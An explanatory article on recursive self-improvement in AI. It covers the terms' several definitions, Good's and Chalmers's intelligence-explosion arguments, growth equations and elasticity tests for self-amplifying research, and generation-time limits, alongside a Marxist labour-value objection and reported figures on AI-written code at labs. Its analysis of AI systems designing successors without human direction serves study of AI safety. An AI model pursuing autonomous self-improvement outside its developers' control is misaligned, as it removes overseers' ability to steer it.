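# Recursive self-improvement of AI, and the objection that self-designing machines would lose their value

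## What recursive self-improvement is, and what the objection says

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help design and build more capable successors, which then contribute more to designing the next ones. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century (*All quotes from Irving John Good*, organism.earth). Ord (2026) starts from Good's account of the explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of how such growth might proceed.

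The objection comes from the labour theory of value, which Karl Marx adapted from the classical economists. It holds that a machine owes its value to the human labour that builds and maintains it, so machines that built and maintained themselves would have none. The Marxist economist Michael Roberts gives a full version in an essay published by the think tank CESRAN. He imagines robots that make robots, extract the raw materials and perform every service. He argues that such an economy would produce useful things in abundance while profitability fell towards zero. He predicts that capitalism would never get that far, because profits would run out and investment would stop well before the last worker left. *Total Automation under Capitalism* includes an extract from his later book, Roberts (2018), which labels the fully automatic world "extreme (science fiction?)".

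Good's "better" and Roberts's "value" are different measures. A machine can be superb at designing machines yet contain no human labour, and Roberts does not deny this. His objection therefore bears on RSI only if a loss of value, in his sense, would change what people are able or willing to build. That depends partly on how much of the building the machines do, and building an AI system involves many different jobs.

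### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a very large file of numbers (its weights) together with the code that runs them. Making one begins with specialised chips, which engineers design, factories make from silicon, and other firms install by the tens of thousands in data centres with their own power and cooling. The chips supply computation, which the field calls compute. A developer uses training compute to produce the final model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models.

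Staff also prepare data. They gather text, code and images, filter out what is useless, and build practice environments, which are simulated tasks with some means of scoring the result. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an employee at a frontier company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made by himself.

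A full training run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so researchers first test changes to the data, the network or the training procedure on small models and keep what works. Much of the gain is in algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computation to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit algorithmic progress with cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 by 2026.

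During training itself, the model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over an enormous body of text. In a later phase, the model works through the practice environments, and the program strengthens whatever led to a good score. Engineers watch the run because it can crash. Evaluators test what the finished model can do and whether it is dangerous. The developer then deploys the model, often to its own staff before the public. The loop can close here, because the people who will build the next model can now use this one.

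Toner and colleagues sort the core tasks by the two jobs that drive research at most of these companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, look for bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. Other people raise money, hire, rent and manage the hardware and look after the office space. All the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems, including chip design, is called AI R&D. A successor here means the next system in the line, whether it is a modified copy of the last one or a new model trained from scratch.

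### One name for several grades

Authors use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for at least five different situations, so a claim that "RSI has begun" can be banal or alarming depending on which one the speaker means.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means only that a technology helps to improve itself, as when smiths use hammers to make hammers. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

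Assisted research is a more specific case, in which AI speeds up AI R&D while people still do or direct the work. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" broadly, for any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, and deliberately don't distinguish between helping researchers and replacing them. Ord's examples include a 2016 system that found better procedures for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic those networks run on.

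The next milestone is what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability, which AI reaches when it could, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. A company might still keep its researchers after that point, because habits change slowly or because a regulator insists. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed three finer milestones, which *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reprints among more than two dozen definitions since Good's. At "adequacy", AI systems can just barely keep a sector going without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the humans would, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left.

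Full automation means research that goes on without people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has called it "no-human-involved AI R&D".

Finally, Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. Progress at a laboratory with no human staff could still slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last, while a laboratory with a fixed staff of a hundred could accelerate if its AI kept improving the pace of research.

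"Intelligence explosion" has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the case in which capability reaches infinity in finite time. Good used the term less precisely, and most later authors have used it for a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI. This wider sense is more useful because hardly anyone expects capability to become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a model is called singular growth.

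In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this recursive self-improvement. In June, however, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet". Clark then distinguished two versions in his newsletter, a "maximalist" one, in which a system designs its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity speeds up at a compounding rate. Cunningham also reprints this passage.

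Others define RSI differently. Ord uses the term "very inclusively", to cover everything from cases where humans do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, even if the gains quickly fizzle out. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, uses it to mean a system good enough to design a more powerful version of itself, which can then do the same. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires a compounding loop, in which the improved version makes further improvements. Elon Musk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, said in March that every successive Grok model "is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated.

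Some apparent disagreements are therefore only about words. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the same newspaper that a kind of RSI has been under way for years, since researchers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Both can be right, because Thickstun is describing assisted research and the RAND paper is describing full automation. The term's looseness is also useful to people with something to sell. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who detected in Anthropic's account both sincere belief and "some marketing", and an analyst who noticed that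 very large early investments were going to RSI-themed start-ups.

### Designing, constructing and maintaining

Even if research were fully automated, people would still have a good deal to do, because designing a machine, building it and maintaining it are separate tasks. Self-design means that AI chooses its successor's network, data and training procedure. Self-construction means that machines make the successor. This includes launching and supervising the training run that produces the weights, and building the physical infrastructure the weights depend on, including mines, chip factories, power stations and buildings. Self-maintenance means that machines keep all of this working.

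AI systems have made the most progress where the work is all software. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's model, which traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken two to three days of human work. This was valuable maintenance, but it did not involve physical repairs such as replacing a burnt-out processor or mending a cooling pump.

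The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek make much the same distinction in a 2023 paper that Cunningham excerpts. In their terms, machines "self-replicate" when production runs without people, and "self-improve" when R&D does. On their account, automating production would by itself raise economic growth dramatically, while automating R&D would speed up that rise but might not be enough to cause it alone. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett describe the opposite case, a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers keep improving their own algorithms without people, using a fixed stock of chips.

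Most discussion of RSI at AI companies is about design. Roberts's scenario also requires machines to do the construction and maintenance, and even to mine the ore. An AI company could meet Anthropic's strict definition of RSI and still buy every chip from a supply chain that relies on human workers.

### Why copying is not improving

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann developed the classic model of a machine that makes itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes its parts. A constructor can build any machine from a coded description of it. A copier duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. A controller runs the two in order, and the machine carries a description of all three together.

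To reproduce the machine, the controller first has the copier duplicate the description. It then has the constructor read one copy and assemble a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts. Finally, it attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases that machine, which can repeat the cycle. This avoids an infinite regress because the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself; the machine uses it twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy.

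The offspring is exactly as good as its parent, and so is the thousandth generation, unless something alters the description. Zhang and colleagues explain that random damage to the code for the constructor, copier or controller leaves a machine that cannot reproduce, whereas a change to the code for some additional part passes to the descendants and may, with luck, help them. The improvement comes from variation and selection. Von Neumann held that machines below some minimum number of parts can make only simpler machines, and that machines above it can make others more complex than themselves. But he had no exact definition of complexity.

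A language model's weights are far easier to copy than one of von Neumann's automata, since any computer can duplicate a file. If there is compute to run them, a thousand copies can do more research in parallel than one, which can greatly speed up the loop, but no copy is more capable than the original.

Von Neumann also gave his machine a practically unlimited supply of ready-made parts. Zhang and colleagues consider physical replication irrelevant to language models because they treat them as purely symbolic machines. That is reasonable for a theory of self-modification, but the parts matter to the objection from labour value, because a good share of the labour in an AI system went into making its parts.

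### A criterion, and some hard cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, popularised the term RSI in the 2000s. According to Zhang and colleagues, his definition requires a system's capacity to improve to grow, not just its performance at some task. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later turned this into three levels, which Zhang and colleagues adopt. At the lowest level, a program only alters its own code, as some viruses do. Weak RSI raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the method of improvement, and Zhang and colleagues think no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

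A compiler is a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a processor can execute. Many compilers can compile themselves, and The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) uses them to show how limited self-improvement may be. If a compiler produces efficient code, it can make itself faster by compiling itself. Doing so again brings no further improvement, because the faster version has the same optimisations as the slower one. This feedback fails Yudkowsky's test after one step.

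Chips are harder to classify. Engineers design each generation of processors using software that runs on an earlier one, so better chips increase the capacity to design chips. But the loop is weak and depends on many engineers. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, with the number of researchers held constant, a one per cent larger stock of ideas raises the flow of new ideas by well under one per cent. Steady progress has therefore required more and more research effort. Chip design technically meets the criterion, but the weakness of its loop is a reason to ask how strong any such loop is, as well as whether it exists.

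Some models edit only their scaffolding, which is the control code, tools and instructions that turn a bare model into an agent able to carry out a task. Zhang and colleagues discuss several systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a model rewrites its own scaffolding and keeps the versions that score better. The model may rewrite some of the code that governs the rewriting, so these systems come closer to the criterion than the compiler does. But their weights don't change, and they still depend on tests and scoring rules that people devised. A simpler method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, levels off after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues class nearly all such systems as weak RSI, which seems fair on their evidence.

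The most important case in 2026 is a model that writes most of its developer's code, as Anthropic says Claude does. This counts as recursive self-improvement under Ord's definition but not under Anthropic's, because people still choose the goals. The share of code a model writes is a poor guide to its contribution, since it could write every line of a program whose ideas all came from someone else. Yudkowsky's criterion suggests a better comparison, which is whether each new model is more useful than the last for building models. Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise, to make a small training program run as fast as possible, and recent models have done far better than their predecessors. So some of the capacity to improve has grown, but it is the capacity of a company and a model working together, and nobody knows how much would remain without the company's researchers.

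Yudkowsky did not expect a lasting middle ground between stalling and explosive improvement. According to the summary of his *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that can make significant progress on other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" once someone turns it on itself, and progress at anything like a human scale is wildly improbable. The laboratories' present loop does not refute him, since it still depends on people.

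### The words for value

The objection needs an equally careful vocabulary, and a loaf of bread will do for all of it.

The loaf's use-value is what it is good for, which is feeding someone. It would feed them equally well if a robot had baked it.

The exchange value of a loaf of bread is what it trades for, such as six eggs. That ratio can change from week to week while the loaf stays just as nourishing.

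Its price is the exchange value expressed in money, perhaps two pounds. A bad harvest or a rival bakery next door will move it.

Its labour value is the human labour time that such a loaf normally takes, including the labour already in the flour and in the part of the oven that each baking wears out. A clumsy baker who needs twice as long therefore produces a loaf of the same value.

When Marx writes "value" without qualification, he means labour value. Surplus value is the value workers add beyond the value of their wages, and Marx considers it the source of profit. *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), an essay in the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, states that only labour creates value, however clever machines become.

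An obvious retort to the objection is that robots add something when they turn ore into cars. Roberts replies that they add use-value, not exchange value. But he describes exchange value as value "measured in labour time", so he uses one term for both what a thing trades for and how much labour it took to make. The objection makes two separate claims. The first, that goods made with no human labour have no labour value, is true by definition. The second, that these goods would therefore fetch no price and yield no profit, is about how markets behave and could be false.

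The computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who defends the labour theory, concedes the first point. In *Why aren't non-labourers sources of value?*, Cockshott (2005) writes that the question of who produces value is "at the one level definitional", and that one could define value to include the work of robots. Such a definition would have to assign a definite number to every commodity, and one would then have to see how much it explained. In the same exchange, on a mailing list for political economists, a correspondent imagined machines that own themselves and draw wages where firms now pay for their upkeep. Levy (2005) objected that robots, at present, are machine tools.

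By this definition, the kind of RSI that AI companies describe would not reduce a model's labour value to zero. Suppose a model designed and trained its successor without human help, on chips that people had made and electricity from a plant that people ran. The successor would have less labour value than a model a thousand engineers had worked on, but the labour in the chips and electricity would still count. Its labour value would be zero only if machines had also made the chips, the chip factory and the power station, and had mined the materials for all three.

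## When improvement feeds on itself

Good needed only two sentences to get from the first ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow. He had been working on the idea for some years. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking about machine intelligence, finds the same mechanism in a paper of Good's from 1959, before he had a name for it. Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

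1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. (This is Good's definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.
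6. Therefore there will be an intelligence explosion.

Anyone who accepts the definition will find little to dispute before step 5. But the definition compares the machine only with people, so the fact that it designs better than its human makers doesn't establish that its successor will design better than it does. That requires extra intelligence to add enough design skill to overcome whatever makes the next design harder. Step 6 then adds a claim about speed, which appears in none of the premises.

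### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as explicit premises so that a critic could see exactly what to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will come soon after AI, and that AI++ will come soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which he considers cautious.

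He supports the premise that there will be AI by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The step to AI+ depends on people having built AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm that programmers can improve or train for longer. Reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing.

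The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. In Chalmers's version, the first AI+ exceeds its maker's intelligence by some amount. If every machine in the line can produce a successor that exceeds it by at least that amount, then enough repetitions will reach AI++, by mathematical induction. The argument depends on this condition, and Chalmers calls the assumption behind it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

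He also shows how it could fail. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, its successor improves on it by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine can build a better one, as Good said, but with these shrinking gains, none will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first machine's makers.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they would be so severe. He points out that fairly small differences in ability among humans lead to enormous differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. This shows that ability matters a great deal to design, but Turing and his contemporaries faced the same problem at the same time, whereas each machine in Good's sequence has to improve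 on a better machine than the last one did. Chalmers's stronger reply is that the thesis only has to hold for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence, which might be a hundred.

He also concedes that "soon after" needs its own premise. He suggests that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain, so later steps would go faster than the step from humans to AI+. That is plausible for thinking but less so for experiments and training runs, whose length depends on how fast the computers can run them.

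The claim that each step gains as much as the last has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the gains are measured. Chalmers admits that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. Ord gives an example from chess. On the Elo scale, the usual rating for players, computers have improved roughly in a straight line. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure they have improved exponentially.

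Each of Chalmers's premises also includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops capable systems from using their capacity to build better ones, such as a war, a ban, a lack of interest or a shortage of resources. The end to investment that Roberts predicts would be a defeater, since Roberts disputes only whether anyone would pay for the better machines, not the proportionality thesis. Chalmers discusses money in a single sentence, suggesting that there would probably be enough money and energy for many generations.

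### An equation for research

To find out whether the steps shrink or grow, one needs a model in which progress both helps and hinders further progress. The economist Charles Jones published one in 1995, and researchers have since applied it to AI. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which in AI can mean algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is.

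The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may run the same experiment, and a large group spends more of its time on coordination, so doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers raises the output of ideas by about 52 per cent, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24 per cent if the number of researchers stays the same.

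Progress by a fixed group of human researchers will therefore always slow down in percentage terms. To keep growth steady with these values, the group has to expand by about 59 per cent for every doubling of A. According to Ord, Jones thought this was roughly what had happened in history, with better technology supporting an exponentially growing population and the larger population keeping technology growing.

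Now let AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute available to run them multiplied by how efficiently they use it:

L = compute × A

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (compute)^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes δ (compute)^λ A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the output of ideas by 2^λ, and it also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and is exactly exponential if the two are equal. All of this happens on a fixed stock of chips.

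With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. With the values swapped, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more time than the one before. These small changes compound over successive doublings. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
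|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

In the accelerating case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. This is singular growth, and it occurs in Jones's equation whenever λ exceeds β, even slightly.

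Some authors write the same test as λ/β > 1. When growth is steady, this ratio is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI supplies the effort, every doubling of A also doubles effort, so the process speeds up when each doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of A. In the example, λ/β is 1.5 with the values one way round and 0.67 with them swapped. The ratio is useful in practice because Cunningham and colleagues show that under steady growth it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both of which researchers can try to measure. How fast the doublings shorten, however, depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1 the ratio is 3, twice as high as before, but the difference is still 0.2, so each doubling still takes 13 per cent less time than the last.

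The test doesn't include the constant δ or the amount of compute. Doubling δ would halve every figure in the table, but the ratio between successive doubling times would stay the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with its own model of feedback and rising difficulty, in which more productive research can make progress faster without making it self-amplifying. Very fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop. A system can also cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

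The model is cruder than its name suggests. As Ord notes, it describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, since A measures how cheaply an AI researcher runs. The machines become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent, and presumably would where that worked better.

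L is the amount of work done, and the equation gives the same answer whether people or machines do it. Roberts's objection could apply to the model only through compute, which somebody has to buy. The calculation above holds compute fixed, so it leaves out both the cost of chips and any revenue that might pay for more of them.

### Adding up the loops

Real laboratories employ people as well as AI, and efficiency affects research by more than one route. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more general test based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. They draw AI progress as a diagram with an arrow from each input to each output, and assign each arrow an elasticity. They then multiply the elasticities along each route that leads from algorithmic efficiency back to the speed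 at which efficiency improves, add up the results, and compare the sum with one.

In their basic model, efficiency affects further research in two ways. The direct way, which is Jones's, is that the efficiency already achieved makes further improvements easier or harder to find. The other, which they call the core feedback loop, is that efficiency affects the capabilities of AI models, which in turn affect research.

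Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one per cent gain in efficiency raises the speed of improvement by 0.5 per cent through the direct route. It also raises a model's capability score by 2 per cent, and each one per cent of capability speeds up research by 0.2 per cent. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and adding the direct route gives 0.9. A one per cent gain in efficiency therefore raises the speed of improvement by only 0.9 per cent, so growth in percentage terms slows. If models become more useful to researchers, so that 0.2 rises to 0.3, the core loop's strength rises to 0.6 and the total to 1.1. The same gain in efficiency then raises the speed of improvement by 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates.

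Jones's equation with AI labour is a special case. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the direct route contributes 1 − β = 0.6. The loop through AI labour contributes another 0.6, because a one per cent gain in efficiency adds one per cent to the workforce, which adds 0.6 per cent to the output of ideas. The total is 1.2. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, it is 0.8.

The general test covers a laboratory with a fixed human staff as well as a fully automated one, and it doesn't depend much on how one scores capability. If a different scoring system doubled the percentage gain in capability from each gain in efficiency, it would also halve the effect of each percentage point of capability on research, so the product of the two would stay the same.

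Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. A machine that surpassed every human researcher would certainly strengthen the core loop, but it would not guarantee a sum above one. Nobody can use the test to draw conclusions about the present without measured numbers, and the most important number, the effect of capability on research, is also the hardest to measure.

A single company may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several research organisations and finds that improvements they share can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. Suppose the loops in each of two equal laboratories add up to 0.8 on the elasticity test, and a one per cent gain at either laboratory speeds up improvement at the other by 0.3 per cent, through published papers or departing staff. If both improve by one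 per cent, each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so the pair is self-amplifying, although an auditor who examined either laboratory alone would conclude that its progress was bound to die out.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Good's machine was better than people at everything, so he had no reason to ask which ability drove its self-improvement. Chalmers's argument needs only some ability that can increase itself, such as programming, because better programmers can create still better ones. He argues this way partly to meet the objection that there may be no single thing called intelligence. An explosion in programming ability would then raise other abilities to the extent that they depend on programming or correlate with it. Chalmers thinks this more likely for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy, though a very good designer might be able to create happy systems without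 being happy itself.

Cunningham and colleagues build the same distinction into their model. Narrow capabilities help to improve algorithms, while broad capabilities produce things of value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the test for acceleration, because only they feed back into research. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI more efficient while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm rose no faster than before.

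Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if they keep responding to gains in efficiency. Suppose the loops add up to 1.1, but each one per cent gain in efficiency also weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.2 per cent. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9, so their growth slows while the growth of efficiency speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if more compute and better algorithms are enough to beat humans at optimising code, while other work depends on data that nobody has collected. They admit that this division is too clean. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, which include much of mathematics and software as well as AI research, so a "narrow" acceleration would still have considerable effects outside the laboratory.

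Ord reaches a similar conclusion by considering the end of an intelligence explosion. Even an AI system with unlimited computation might do poorly at work that can't be scored cleanly, because current training methods rely heavily on scores. He also warns against a popular measure from the research organisation METR, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. A model that became perfectly reliable at the tasks in METR's test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or be unable to learn from a few examples.

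A narrow acceleration might make AI much cheaper, but it would not by itself produce Roberts's fully automatic economy, which requires broad capabilities.

### Growth spurts

Even if the elasticities sum to more than one, the total may not stay above one, because they change as a system improves. AI will almost certainly help with some parts of training a model more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary "growth spurts".

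If a training process has two necessary stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them, a tenfold improvement cuts that stage to 5 units and the total from 100 to 55. A second tenfold improvement saves only another 4.5 units. The total can never fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. A one per cent improvement in the stage raises overall efficiency by half a per cent at first, but by only about 0.09 per cent after the first tenfold gain. Every loop that runs through that stage weakens in the same proportion, and the spurt ends unless AI starts to help with the other stage as well.

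Other spurts end because the task has a limit. If the low-level routines that do a model's arithmetic already use 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, they can be made at most twice as fast. But some algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still have a long way to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where improvements are easy to test, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller ones where they are hard to test, such as inventing a new kind of network. A researcher can time a faster routine in seconds but may have to train a whole model to judge a new design.

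For a while, outside observers would be unable to tell a spurt from the start of a lasting acceleration. A laboratory could honestly report that its AI was speeding up its own improvement, and the improvement could still stop a few months later.

### How long each round takes

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain in efficiency went straight back into research. In practice, a better training method helps only after somebody has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Ord compares this with a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before the next round of amplification can start, so the volume rises in steps. With 30 metres between them, each step would last about a tenth of a second, which is so short that the howl seems continuous. In AI research the steps can last months or years,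 which changes the mathematics.

Ord calls the time taken by one trip round the loop the generation time. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each trip achieves. Suppose each generation takes a year but the gains grow, so that successive models are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as capable as their predecessors. The doubling time falls towards zero, since more doublings fit into each successive year. Capability still never becomes infinite, because by any date only a finite number of generations have passed and each has added a finite amount.

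So in a model with discrete steps, singular growth needs infinitely many generations within a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs if and only if two conditions hold. His Zeno condition requires generation times to shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, and his boundlessness condition requires capability to grow without limit over the generations.

Even if generation times approach zero, they can shrink too slowly for a singularity, however large the gains. If the first generation takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third, and so on, a thousand generations take about seven and a half years and a million take about fourteen. The total keeps rising without limit, though very slowly, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed. If the times are instead a year, a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, all the generations together take less than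 20 months. If generations arrive quickly enough, the gains can be small, and can even shrink from one generation to the next, as long as their total has no limit.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave the classic example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems take over the research behind this. Once speed has doubled, these systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

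Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of an explosion in intelligence, though the two fit together well. If each generation were twice as fast as the last and only 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. The 10 per cent gain can stay constant because each generation takes half as long as the one before.

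The outcome changes if no generation can take less than three months, because engineers need that long to design, make and install faster chips. The first four doublings happen as before, after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and make computers 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every three months, so it grows exponentially, 16-fold each year. After four years, when Solomonoff's original sequence reaches infinity, these computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are 512 times as fast.

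A minimum length for each round prevents infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. Before AI took over, computer performance doubled every two years, or grew about 41 per cent a year. Ord thinks growth in a real explosion might start at that human pace, speed up as AI systems shortened each round, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as the technology approached its limits.

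A floor leads to exponential growth only if each generation multiplies capability by the same factor. If each generation added a fixed amount, growth would be linear. If the factor kept increasing, as with monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30, and so on, growth would be faster than any exponential but would not reach infinity at any date. Ord shows that rising growth rates need not lead to a singularity. A modeller using the continuous version of Jones's equation would wrongly expect one, because that equation allows nothing between exponential and singular growth.

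A minimum generation time seems very likely. According to Ord, the loops that might contribute to RSI take anywhere from seconds (an agent rewriting its own scaffolding) to months (a better training method) to decades (a replacement for the most advanced chip-making machines). The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains quickly if nothing else changed. An AI company could shorten the longer ones, perhaps by a great deal, but each includes some work that takes a minimum amount of time. On this point Ord's argument is more convincing than the equations that lead to infinity, because those equations eventually require a training run to take less than a second.

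His result also means that measurements can't settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on how the whole sequence continues. A sum of elasticities above one over some period is evidence of an explosion but can't confirm it, and a sum below one can't rule it out. He suggests that regulators might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. The figures would be useful even if singular growth were impossible, because a process that ran at a constant ten times the speed of human research would make a decade of progress every year.

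## How much of the work of building a successor AI systems do

As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the new code at several leading AI companies, run many of the experiments and find many of the bugs. People still choose nearly all the research questions and decide which answers to believe.

Almost everything outsiders know about AI's share of this work comes from the AI companies. Toner and colleagues describe the evidence as "patchy, voluntary releases of information", and consider it insufficient for measuring how automated AI R&D has become. The companies also count different things, such as lines of code, hours of agent time or scores on a test. None of them measures how much a more capable model speeds up research, which is the number needed for the elasticity test.

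### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and edit files by itself. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the figure at 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Even the lower figure may be an underestimate, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's lines, and other software generates some of the lines not credited to Claude. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google.

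The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. If Claude writes 200 lines for something a person would do in 50, the count quadruples but no more work gets done. Many staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, though they don't all agree.

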